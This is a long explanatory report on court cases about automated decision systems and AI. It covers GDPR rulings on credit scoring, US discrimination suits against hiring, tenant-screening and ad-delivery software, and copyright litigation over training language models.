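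South Wales Police did so in 2022 with a new policy. The next year, Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported that at some settings the software's errors didn't differ significantly by race or sex. British police forces scanned about 4.7 million faces in 2024. London's police say that live scanning led to more than 900 arrests in the year to September 2025, with only ten false alerts. Since Bridges sued, the rules and testing have improved, but police also use face recognition far more. People who wanted safeguards could call that a success, but it is hard to see how those who wanted the cameras gone could.

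### Which rulings bound other agencies?

*Bridges* probably had the widest legal effect, because it set a precedent for all of England and Wales. National police guidance followed in 2022, and in December 2025 the government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework.

The Robodebt cases changed far more people's finances but made much less law. The government agreed to the orders in Amato's case, and as Fraser and Stardust point out, the orders approving the class settlement set no binding precedent either. The cases affected so many people because a single agency ran the whole scheme. The decisions in Houston, Idaho and The Hague have inspired people elsewhere, but they came from trial judges and set no precedent.

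Even a higher court's ruling may affect only the practice in dispute if officials read it narrowly. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court barred the border police from using skin colour as a basis for identity checks. According to the state commission, the government concluded that the ruling did not affect its wider use of data-driven profiling.

In 2022 Michigan's supreme court ruled that people wrongly accused by MiDAS, the state's automated unemployment insurance system, could sue the state for damages for violating their rights under Michigan's constitution. A few months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million. The ruling isn't limited to unemployment benefits or to software, so other Michigan agencies that take people's property without due process now risk owing damages as well as refunds.

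## What have courts required of companies that score people by algorithm?

Governments have a duty to follow a fair procedure, but a private company can usually turn people down without a hearing. The score behind the refusal often comes from a specialist firm, which can respond to complaints by saying that the bank, landlord or employer made the final decision. European courts have largely rejected that defense and required scoring firms to explain individual scores. American courts have allowed discrimination claims against such firms to proceed, but the clearest product changes there have come from settlements.

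### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing a loan. A company may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the result.

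SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, said it made no decisions because it only gave lenders a score predicting whether someone would repay, and the lenders chose what to do with it. After a lender rejected one woman, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which had never interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR before, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

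The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA*, held that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused applicants with poor scores. The judges also worried that if only the lender's action counted as a decision, the lender would have to explain a calculation it had never seen, while the agency that had done the calculation would owe no explanation. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* concludes that both the agency and the lender must now comply with Article 22. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the article's restriction on automated decisions applies even if the person never invokes it.

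The reasoning also applies outside credit. A firm that ranks job applicants or tenants for European customers makes automated decisions if the customers mostly follow its rankings. But the CJEU didn't define how "strongly" a customer must rely on a score, so a lender can try to escape the ruling by having staff look at a few other facts before refusing credit. SCHUFA has since moved to a simpler score built from twelve criteria that people can look up. The ruling probably encouraged this change, although SCHUFA had begun to promise more openness beforehand.

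The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would also loosen Article 22. A company could rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even if a human could have made the same decision.

### What a company has to explain

The next question was how much a scoring firm must reveal. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court had ruled that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't provided it. The customer then asked a court to enforce that ruling, and the court needed to know what information would count as meaningful.

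In February 2025 the CJEU answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It may be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address two years longer.

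Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on an Austrian law that generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that this general exception conflicts with EU law. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The ruling goes further than the Houston teachers' case, in which the software firm could keep its code secret. But it gives the customer only an explanation, so someone who learns that her score depends heavily on her postcode has no right under this ruling to a different score.

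### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had already found it hard to get explanations from unwilling companies. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps workers obtain their data, brought their cases in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European base. Some drivers wanted to know why Uber had accused them of fraud and closed their accounts. Others asked how Uber matched drivers with passengers and set fares. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that the Ola drivers asked about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile".

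Uber argued that Article 22 didn't apply because staff reviewed the fraud cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 because Uber hadn't shown that its staff did much more than give symbolic approval. The appeal court ruled largely in the drivers' favour in all three cases. It also held that trade secrets didn't justify withholding information that drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

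Six months later a judge found that Uber still hadn't explained the dismissals of two drivers, one in Britain and one in Portugal. Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that the judge wondered whether Uber was deliberately withholding the information. Uber's revenue that year was about $37 billion, so it took in the equivalent of each day's penalty in roughly four seconds. No public record seems to show whether the two drivers ever got a full explanation, or how far Ola complied before it left Britain in 2024.

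The drivers may gain more from legislation. An EU directive on platform work requires a human to decide whether to close a worker's account and entitles the worker to an explanation. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

### How disparate impact works

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so most challenges to scoring rely on discrimination law. It would be very hard to prove that a software company meant to exclude women or Black people. Under the theory of disparate impact, which the Supreme Court adopted for employment in 1971, plaintiffs can rely on a practice's unequal effects instead of proving intent.

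Suppose 1,000 men and 500 women apply for jobs through a screening tool. The tool advances 300 of the men and 90 of the women.

- The selection rate is 30% for men and 18% for women.
- The women's rate is 18 ÷ 30, or 60%, of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat anything below 80% as a warning sign.
- If sex made no difference, a gap this large would almost never arise by chance. It is about five standard deviations from zero, and courts usually take two or three as significant.

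The number of applicants matters as well as the selection rates. If there were only 50 applicants of each sex and the tool advanced 15 men and 9 women, the rates would still be 30% and 18%, but the gap would be only about 1.4 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance.

A gap doesn't by itself make the tool unlawful. The plaintiffs must show that a particular practice caused it. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business, and the plaintiffs can reply that an equally good alternative would have had less unequal effects. The defence is easier in age cases, where the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. All of this requires data on who applied and who got through, which the software company and its customers normally keep private.

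### Is Workday the employers' agent?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. Some rejections arrived within hours. He sued Workday in February 2023, and his case has become the main test of whether the maker of hiring software is liable for discrimination.

Workday's customers do the hiring, but federal discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be an agent, because employers had allegedly given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that her reasoning depended heavily on the degree of automation. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. Strydom (2026) stresses in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point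 at the Employer’s Own Settings* that the agent theory covers what Workday's AI does, but not screening on criteria that an employer chose for itself.

The agency theory closes much the same legal gap as *SCHUFA* did in Europe. An employer may not know how the software ranks applicants, and without the theory, the company that does know would owe them nothing.

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley's age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which resembles a class action but includes only people who choose to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, found that everyone in the collective shared one question, whether Workday's recommendations disadvantage people over 40. The answer didn't depend on how much weight each employer gave the recommendations. According to Law and the Workplace's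 *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Workday had warned that the collective could include hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Lin replied that the huge scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice of the case. Just over 15,000 people have joined.

Preliminary certification requires little more than plausible allegations, and the plaintiffs have since struggled to get evidence. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes two defeats for them in May 2026. Workday did not have to hand over its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. It also did not have to produce its customers' records on applicants, because it had no right to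 obtain them on demand, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the collective and refuse to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. For most of those who joined, Workday says it sees no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data doesn't include it, and that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

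This last point comes from the recollections of people who joined a lawsuit because employers kept rejecting them, so it is weak evidence about whether the software made rejection more likely. A proper comparison of selection rates would be much stronger. But the plaintiffs have the burden of proof, so the lack of that data hurts them more than it hurts Workday. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

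Little evidence so far suggests that the case has made Workday more cautious about selling AI. In 2024, a year after Mobley sued, the company bought HiredScore, whose tools are now part of the dispute. Unfortunately, the clearest lesson for other companies may be to run bias tests under the direction of lawyers so that the results stay privileged, as Maatman and his co-authors, who advise employers, recommend. This gives companies a safer way to test, but applicants and the public won't see the results. New York City's hiring audit law, by contrast, requires employers to publish selection rates.

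### SafeRent stops scoring voucher holders

A lawsuit over tenant screening has changed a product more than *Mobley* has, though only for some tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays most of a poor tenant's rent. The screening company SafeRent scored her 324, and the landlord required 443. She offered proof that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, but the landlord wouldn't reconsider.

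Louis and another tenant argued that SafeRent's score gave too much weight to credit history and debts unrelated to rent, and ignored housing vouchers. Black and Hispanic tenants have lower credit scores on average and are more likely to use vouchers, so the score allegedly had a disparate impact on them. SafeRent replied that landlords make the decisions. In July 2023 a judge let the claims proceed, but that same month a judge in Connecticut accepted a similar defence after a trial over SafeRent's older product for screening criminal records. The law on screening firms was therefore still unsettled when SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million.

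The settlement, approved in November 2024, bars SafeRent for five years from giving landlords scores or accept-or-decline recommendations for voucher holders, unless an outside body has checked the score for fairness. The restriction applies nationwide. Landlords can still see the underlying credit and eviction records, and SafeRent can still score other tenants, including Black and Hispanic tenants without vouchers. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement does not bind its competitors.

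### Meta's housing advertisements

The Justice Department obtained a much deeper technical change from Meta. In 2019 civil rights groups had settled private suits, and the settlements stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode. But Meta's software still selected which users in the advertiser's chosen audience saw each advertisement, based on predictions of who was likely to respond. It could therefore show an advertisement mostly to white people even if the advertiser had asked to reach everyone.

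In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements and settled the same day. The civil penalty was only $115,054, the legal maximum. Meta also had to drop a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and build a new ad delivery system under court supervision.

The new system compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone who was eligible to see it, by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. It then adjusts how strongly the advertisement competes for space in different users' feeds. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but 62% of the views, the gap is 12 percentage points. Meta's targets covered most housing advertisements. By the end of 2023, it had to keep the gap to 10 points or less for 91.7% of them by sex, and for 81% by race or ethnicity. The independent reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, reported that Meta was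 meeting its targets. Meta also extended the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement didn't require.

Basileal Imana and colleagues, who tested the system from outside in 2025, were more critical. They found that it reduced the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement also counts views rather than individuals, so Meta can improve its figures by showing an advertisement for a flat twice to the same woman, or to fewer men, without reaching any more women. These are serious flaws in the targets, but outsiders could find them only because the settlement had set precise ones. The agreement was due to end in June 2026. Whether Meta then keeps a system that makes its advertising more expensive will show how much of the change depended on supervision.

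### Credit reports and broken promises

Some plaintiffs now bring claims that don't require proving discrimination. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, job applicants argue that a hiring-software company is legally a credit-reporting agency. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers reports on a person's character and reputation as well as debts, including reports used by employers. If Eightfold's ratings are such reports, applicants must be able to see what the company holds on them and correct mistakes. Eightfold denies the allegation that it gathers data on applicants from around the internet, and says it uses what applicants and employers provide.

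*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) treats *Kistler* and *Mobley* as tests of two separate theories of liability. The credit-reporting theory in *Kistler* looks easier to prove because it depends on what Eightfold told people, and plaintiffs don't need to compare selection rates. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also provides $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, the kind of predictable payout that made BIPA attractive to class-action firms. A win could give American applicants something close to the explanation that *Dun & Bradstreet* requires in Europe, but it wouldn't stop a company from using a biased score that it had properly disclosed.

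Patients' families have used contract law against UnitedHealth, America's largest health insurer. They allege that it cut off care that doctors thought necessary by relying on nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide. In February 2025 a judge ruled that federal Medicare law displaced most of the claims, but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, because its plan documents said clinical staff would make coverage decisions.

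The families allege that the program is wrong 90% of the time, since that is roughly how often patients win when they appeal a denial. But only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and they presumably have some of the strongest cases, so the true error rate could be much lower. The contract claim depends on what the insurer's documents promised, not on the error rate. An insurer can rewrite those documents for next year's customers, although Medicare's rules limit how far it can leave denials to software.

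### Private suits without federal support

The federal government has largely stopped helping such plaintiffs. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, had backed Mobley against Workday's early attempt to end his case. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The guidance on hiring algorithms that the EEOC had cited in the case is no longer on its website. According to Mills, a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main job discrimination law.

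But an executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so people can still sue over race or sex discrimination in hiring. Disparate-impact claims in housing are less secure, because they rest on a 5–4 Supreme Court decision from 2015 that the present court could overturn.

Age claims by job applicants are the most vulnerable. Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination law protects only existing employees from disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts agree, according to HR Dive. It argued in part that a 2024 Supreme Court ruling freed judges from having to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, because the agency's reading here favoured applicants. Lin rejected Workday's position in March and refused in July to let it appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An appeals court could later side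 with Workday and end the age claims of all 15,000 people. But the 2024 ruling also helps plaintiffs, because judges need not defer to the June memo either.

State law offers another way to challenge these companies. In June Lin let the *Mobley* plaintiffs add claims under California's discrimination law, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday is directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are also liable. Because many AI companies are based in California, the state's law could protect applicants across the country. State attorneys general can also act. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general obtained $2.5 million and changes in lending practices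 from the student lender Earnest, partly over the unequal effects of its automated underwriting.

Private plaintiffs will find it harder to replace the government as an investigator. A federal agency can demand records before it sues and doesn't have to persuade a judge to certify a class. Mobley's lawyers have spent more than three years on his case without obtaining the applicant data they need. The private suits of 2019 got Meta to change the options it showed advertisers, but it took the Justice Department to get Meta to change its ad delivery software.

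## Has copyright litigation changed how AI models are trained?

Copyright suits have changed where AI companies get books and what their products will reproduce, but the companies still train on a great deal of unlicensed material. American copyright owners have much the same bargaining power as plaintiffs under BIPA. If they registered the copyright in time, a court can award them statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. AI companies mostly rely on fair use, the US defence that allows some copying of protected works without permission.

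### Three acts and four factors

A developer can copy a book at three stages. It first acquires the text by buying, scraping or downloading it. It copies the text again during training, when software adjusts the model to better predict the next word. The finished model may then reproduce passages for a user. Each act can infringe copyright separately, so a company can still owe money for how it got its books even if a court finds the training lawful.

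Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* compares fair use to a safety valve for copyright, because copying without permission sometimes serves the public interest. To decide whether copying is fair, judges weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original.
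2. The nature of the original. Factual works get less protection than creative ones.
3. How much the copier took, compared with what its purpose required.
4. The effect on the market for the original.

AI companies' preferred precedent is the Google Books case. Google had scanned millions of library books without permission so that people could search them and see short extracts. In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York held that this was fair use, because a search tool serves a different purpose from a book and the extracts were too short to replace one.

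### Two wins for AI companies, for different reasons

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other in copyright cases about language models. Both held that training on books was highly transformative and ultimately fair use (Sag, 2026, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*), though they disagreed about much else.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* concerned more than seven million pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded from "shadow libraries" (websites that share books illegally) and millions of printed books that it later bought, cut from their bindings, scanned and threw away. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival books. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each digital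 file replaced a paper copy. But he ruled that keeping the pirated books in a permanent general library, including some that Anthropic might never use for training, was not fair use. The authors didn't allege that Anthropic's chatbot had reproduced their books for users.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria considered three kinds of market harm:

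- Llama might reproduce the books. The evidence showed that it couldn't produce more than about 50 words from any of them, even when an expert tried to make it do so.
- The authors had lost the fees Meta would have paid for a licence. Chhabria rejected this as circular, since a copier always avoids paying a fee, and the fourth factor would then favour the owner in every case.
- Llama could flood the market with competing books. This theory, called market dilution, doesn't require any copied sentences. A model trained on romance novels might generate so many new ones that human novelists sell fewer.

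Chhabria thought that market dilution would often defeat fair use, and he criticised Alsup for dismissing it. But the plaintiffs had barely argued the point and had no useful evidence for it, so Meta won. Chhabria stressed that the ruling covered only the thirteen plaintiffs and didn't mean that Meta's training was lawful.

The judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated building a pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification. Chhabria judged the downloads by their eventual purpose, training, but left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files while downloading them. Sag is closer to Chhabria and argues that an unsavoury source matters only for its effect on the market. Alsup's approach led to the largest payment in any AI copyright case so far.

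### What Anthropic paid for

After Alsup certified a class of copyright owners, Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated books and agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work before legal fees. The settlement covered 482,460 works, about 7% of the pirated files, because many files were duplicates and many books had no timely US registration. Statutory damages would have ranged from $362 million, at the minimum of $750 per work, to $72 billion, at the maximum of $150,000, so Anthropic paid about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum.

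Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. It didn't have to withdraw or retrain any model, and it got no licence for future training. The settlement released only claims over past conduct, and none over what the models produce.

Alsup gave the agreement preliminary approval on 25 September 2025. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates final approval to July 2026, but other coverage doesn't seem to confirm this. Anthropic pays in four instalments, and the last, of $450 million plus interest, is due in September 2027.

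The settlement gives other companies a strong reason to buy books instead of pirating them. If a second-hand copy costs $10, Anthropic could have bought one of each work for less than $5 million. Even if scanning doubled that, the total would be less than $15 million, which is the expected cost of a 1% chance of a $1.5 billion settlement.

The litigation gives AI companies much less reason to buy licences. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors a deal in which a technology company would pay $5,000 per book for three years of training use, split equally between author and publisher. At that rate, licences for all the works in Anthropic's piracy settlement would have cost $2.4 billion, more than the company paid to settle. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, a company also needs no licence to train on a book it has bought.

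### The first ruling by an appeals court

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, won a very different decision on 29 September 2026. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held that the start-up Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by training an AI search engine on Westlaw's headnotes. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment, written by Westlaw's editors.

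*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court's opinion, explains how Ross used Westlaw's headnotes. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passages were usually the ones that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Ross's software learned from these examples which passages answer a question. It never showed users a headnote or generated text of its own.

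The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware first had to decide whether the memo questions came from the headnotes or from the judgments, which nobody owns. It found that copying was beyond reasonable dispute for 2,243 headnotes. The appeal judges agreed that these were original enough for copyright, since editors had to choose which points to include and how to express them. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways.

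On the first factor, Ross argued that training was a new purpose. Montgomery-Reeves accepted that training "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use", in a passage quoted by TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). But she focused on the resulting product. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a tool that did the same. The Google Books case didn't help Ross, because Google's search tool could lead people to buy the books, whereas Ross advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw and some law firms switched.

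Ross also relied on older cases in which software companies had to copy code to make their programs work with someone else's. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court answered that Ross could have written its own questions from about ten million free judgments. Ross chose headnotes because they were quicker, but "ease is not a justification for copying". On the third fair use factor, the amount copied, the court similarly found that Ross had taken more than it needed, even though it took less than 0.1% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes.

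Market harm was straightforward, because Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. Thomson Reuters had also claimed harm to an emerging market for AI training data, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, and the trial judge had accepted this. Klehr's *In a First of Its Kind Ruling, a Delaware Federal Court Rejects* called that part of the 2025 decision very useful to plaintiffs in other AI cases. The appeal court's own summary of its holding relies on Ross's similar purpose and its plan to compete directly, and doesn't mention a market for licences. Mills therefore goes too far in reading the appeal ruling as a general rule that training isn't fair wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging.

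The three cases came out differently on most of the factors:

| Factor | *Bartz* (training) | *Bartz* (pirated library) | *Kadrey* | *Ross* (appeal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic | Authors | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Authors | Ross, slightly |
| Amount taken | Anthropic | Authors | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Market harm | Anthropic | Authors | Meta, for lack of evidence | Thomson Reuters |
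| Fair use? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

### Does *Ross* apply to chatbots?

The Third Circuit called *Ross* "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's AI was not generative, meaning it created no new text. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the reach of the court's reasoning to be tested almost immediately. Madigan (2026) takes the rights holders' side in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

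Whether a chatbot resembles Ross depends largely on how broadly a judge describes its purpose. A newspaper can argue that ChatGPT is like Ross because it uses news articles to answer questions that people would otherwise answer by reading the news. OpenAI can reply that the same model also writes code, drafts letters and translates, and that hardly anyone uses a newspaper for those things. The two sides can also disagree about whether the copying was necessary. Ross had free judgments to work from, but no comparable supply of free modern prose could replace all the books and articles in a chatbot's training data. Publishers would say that AI companies could license those works instead.

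*Ross* is probably most dangerous for companies that train a product on one source in order to replace it, such as an AI news service trained on a rival's articles. It lends less support to the claim that every general-purpose model infringes. Critics question whether even the narrower rule fits the earlier cases. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a post on Sag's website, criticizes the trial judge for barely explaining how Ross's hidden copying differed from copying that courts had allowed for Google Books and plagiarism-detection software.

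The Third Circuit isn't generally hostile to fair use. UpCodes, a company, publishes technical standards online without permission once governments have made them part of the law. Earlier in 2026, the court refused to order the standards taken down because UpCodes was likely to win on fair use, according to Reed Smith.

### The case against OpenAI

The next major ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is not bound by any of these decisions but must follow the Google Books case. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases were combined before Stein as *In re OpenAI*. Both sides asked for summary judgment in September 2026, and their motions were still pending in mid-November. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that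 Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs on 6 November.

Creators' groups have filed briefs on both sides. News and music trade groups, actors' and screenwriters' unions, PEN America and the economist Joseph Stiglitz support the plaintiffs. Technology trade groups and investors support OpenAI and Microsoft, as do the American Library Association, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Authors Alliance, which represents writers who want their work to circulate widely. Sag and several other law professors formally support neither party, though most of Sag's arguments would help OpenAI.

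OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from the works and don't reproduce them. The plaintiffs say the companies copied the works without a license and used them to make competing products. The Times has more direct evidence of competition than the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had, because its complaint included long passages of its articles that ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the Times had used highly unusual prompts to get these results. Sag argues that judges should consider what a model produces under realistic conditions, which would make such examples less important.

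The argument about licensing has changed since *Kadrey* because there are now many more licences. In a 1994 case about photocopied journal articles, the appeals court above Stein counted lost licence fees as harm if the market for licences was traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. The plaintiffs can point to the deals OpenAI has signed with publishers. The Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett, argue in a brief that training licences are workable, although they ask for no particular outcome.

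Sag has three answers. First, copyright owners can't control markets for transformative uses. Second, some AI companies pay for access to an archive or to avoid a lawsuit, so their contracts don't prove a broader market for permission to train. Third, nobody could license content on the scale of the internet. The second answer is strong for any particular deal, since a company may well pay a newspaper for fresh articles it couldn't otherwise get. The third is weaker, because the difficulty of licensing every blog doesn't show that OpenAI couldn't have licensed the New York Times.

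A copyright suit can help create the licensing market that later plaintiffs rely on. If publishers' legal threats lead to a hundred licences, the next publisher can argue that licensing is normal. An AI company that wants to preserve its fair use defence therefore has some reason to describe its deals as payments for access, display or technical help rather than for training rights.

Market dilution is harder to predict. Sag considers it a speculative, collective harm that individual copyrights are poorly suited to address. If a thousand novelists each lose a few sales to AI novels, it is hard to say which of their books caused the loss, or whether the model would have written worse novels without any particular book. The authors answer that a company that copies everyone's books shouldn't escape liability just because the harm is so widespread. Judges may well want sales figures before they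 accept either view, and after *Kadrey*, plaintiffs at least know what evidence to collect.

### Munich, London and Luxembourg

European countries have no general fair use defence. Instead, a 2019 EU directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out. European cases have therefore focused on what that exception covers and on whether a trained model contains copies.

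GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT reproduced much of them in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models stored no particular texts and that users were responsible for what they asked for. A Munich court rejected both arguments in November 2025. It held that the model was itself a copy because the lyrics were fixed in its parameters, and that the copyright exception for copies made for analysis does not cover a model that has memorised the work. The judgment was not final because OpenAI could appeal.

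A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about an image generator. Getty Images accused Stability AI of using millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by offering the model in Britain. The judge rejected this claim because the model didn't store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over generated images that included its watermark. It received permission to appeal in December 2025.

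The two rulings differ partly because of the evidence. GEMA could show lyrics coming out of the model, while the London judge had no comparable proof that photographs were stored in Stable Diffusion. If the London ruling stands, a company can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain without infringing copyright there, provided the model hasn't memorised the works.

*Like Company v Google* (C-250/25) could settle more of the law than either case. A Hungarian publisher sued after Google's chatbot summarised one of the publisher's articles. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether training involves copying the works, whether the data-mining exception allows it, and whether Google is responsible when a chatbot repeats part of a press article. The answers will apply throughout the EU, whereas the Munich decision doesn't bind other German courts.

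### What companies now do differently

Companies have changed how they acquire books, sometimes before being sued themselves. Anthropic began buying printed books in early 2024, months before Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued it. But authors had already sued OpenAI and Meta in 2023, and Judge Alsup's opinion in the Bartz case quotes evidence that Anthropic had become "not so gung ho" about pirated books "for legal reasons". The threat of litigation thus seems to have changed Anthropic's behaviour before any court had ruled. Meta had the same warnings and considered licences, but still used shadow libraries.

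Buying and scanning books has since become controversial too. Sag cites an Axios report from August 2026 that someone had urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate AI companies for destroying books. Alsup's ruling may have encouraged them to do so, because he relied on each scan replacing a paper copy. Rightsholders are also still suing over how AI companies acquire works. In early 2026 music publishers who had learned from *Bartz* about Anthropic's downloads sued the company for more than $3 billion over some 20,000 songs. Mills reports that in October Canadian news publishers accused Anthropic of getting around technical protections, a claim that doesn't depend on whether training is fair.

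Lawsuits have also encouraged companies to filter outputs. In January 2025, in an earlier case brought by music publishers, Anthropic agreed to keep its safeguards against reproducing song lyrics and to apply them to future models. A few months later, the publishers failed to get an order against training on the lyrics. Filters leave the training data unchanged, but they cost little compared with retraining, and a company that prevents copying in its outputs has a better fair use defence.

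Licensing has grown a great deal, but it is hard to say how much lawsuits contributed. OpenAI signed its first major news deal, with the Associated Press, in July 2023, before the Times had sued. News Corp's deal, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, came five months after the Times's suit. The Times licensed its work to Amazon in 2025, reportedly for at least $20 million a year, while still suing OpenAI. Even without the threat of a lawsuit, publishers have something to sell, because chatbots need current news. Small publishers and individual writers have less to offer and can't easily afford to sue on their own, so they have generally had to rely on class actions.

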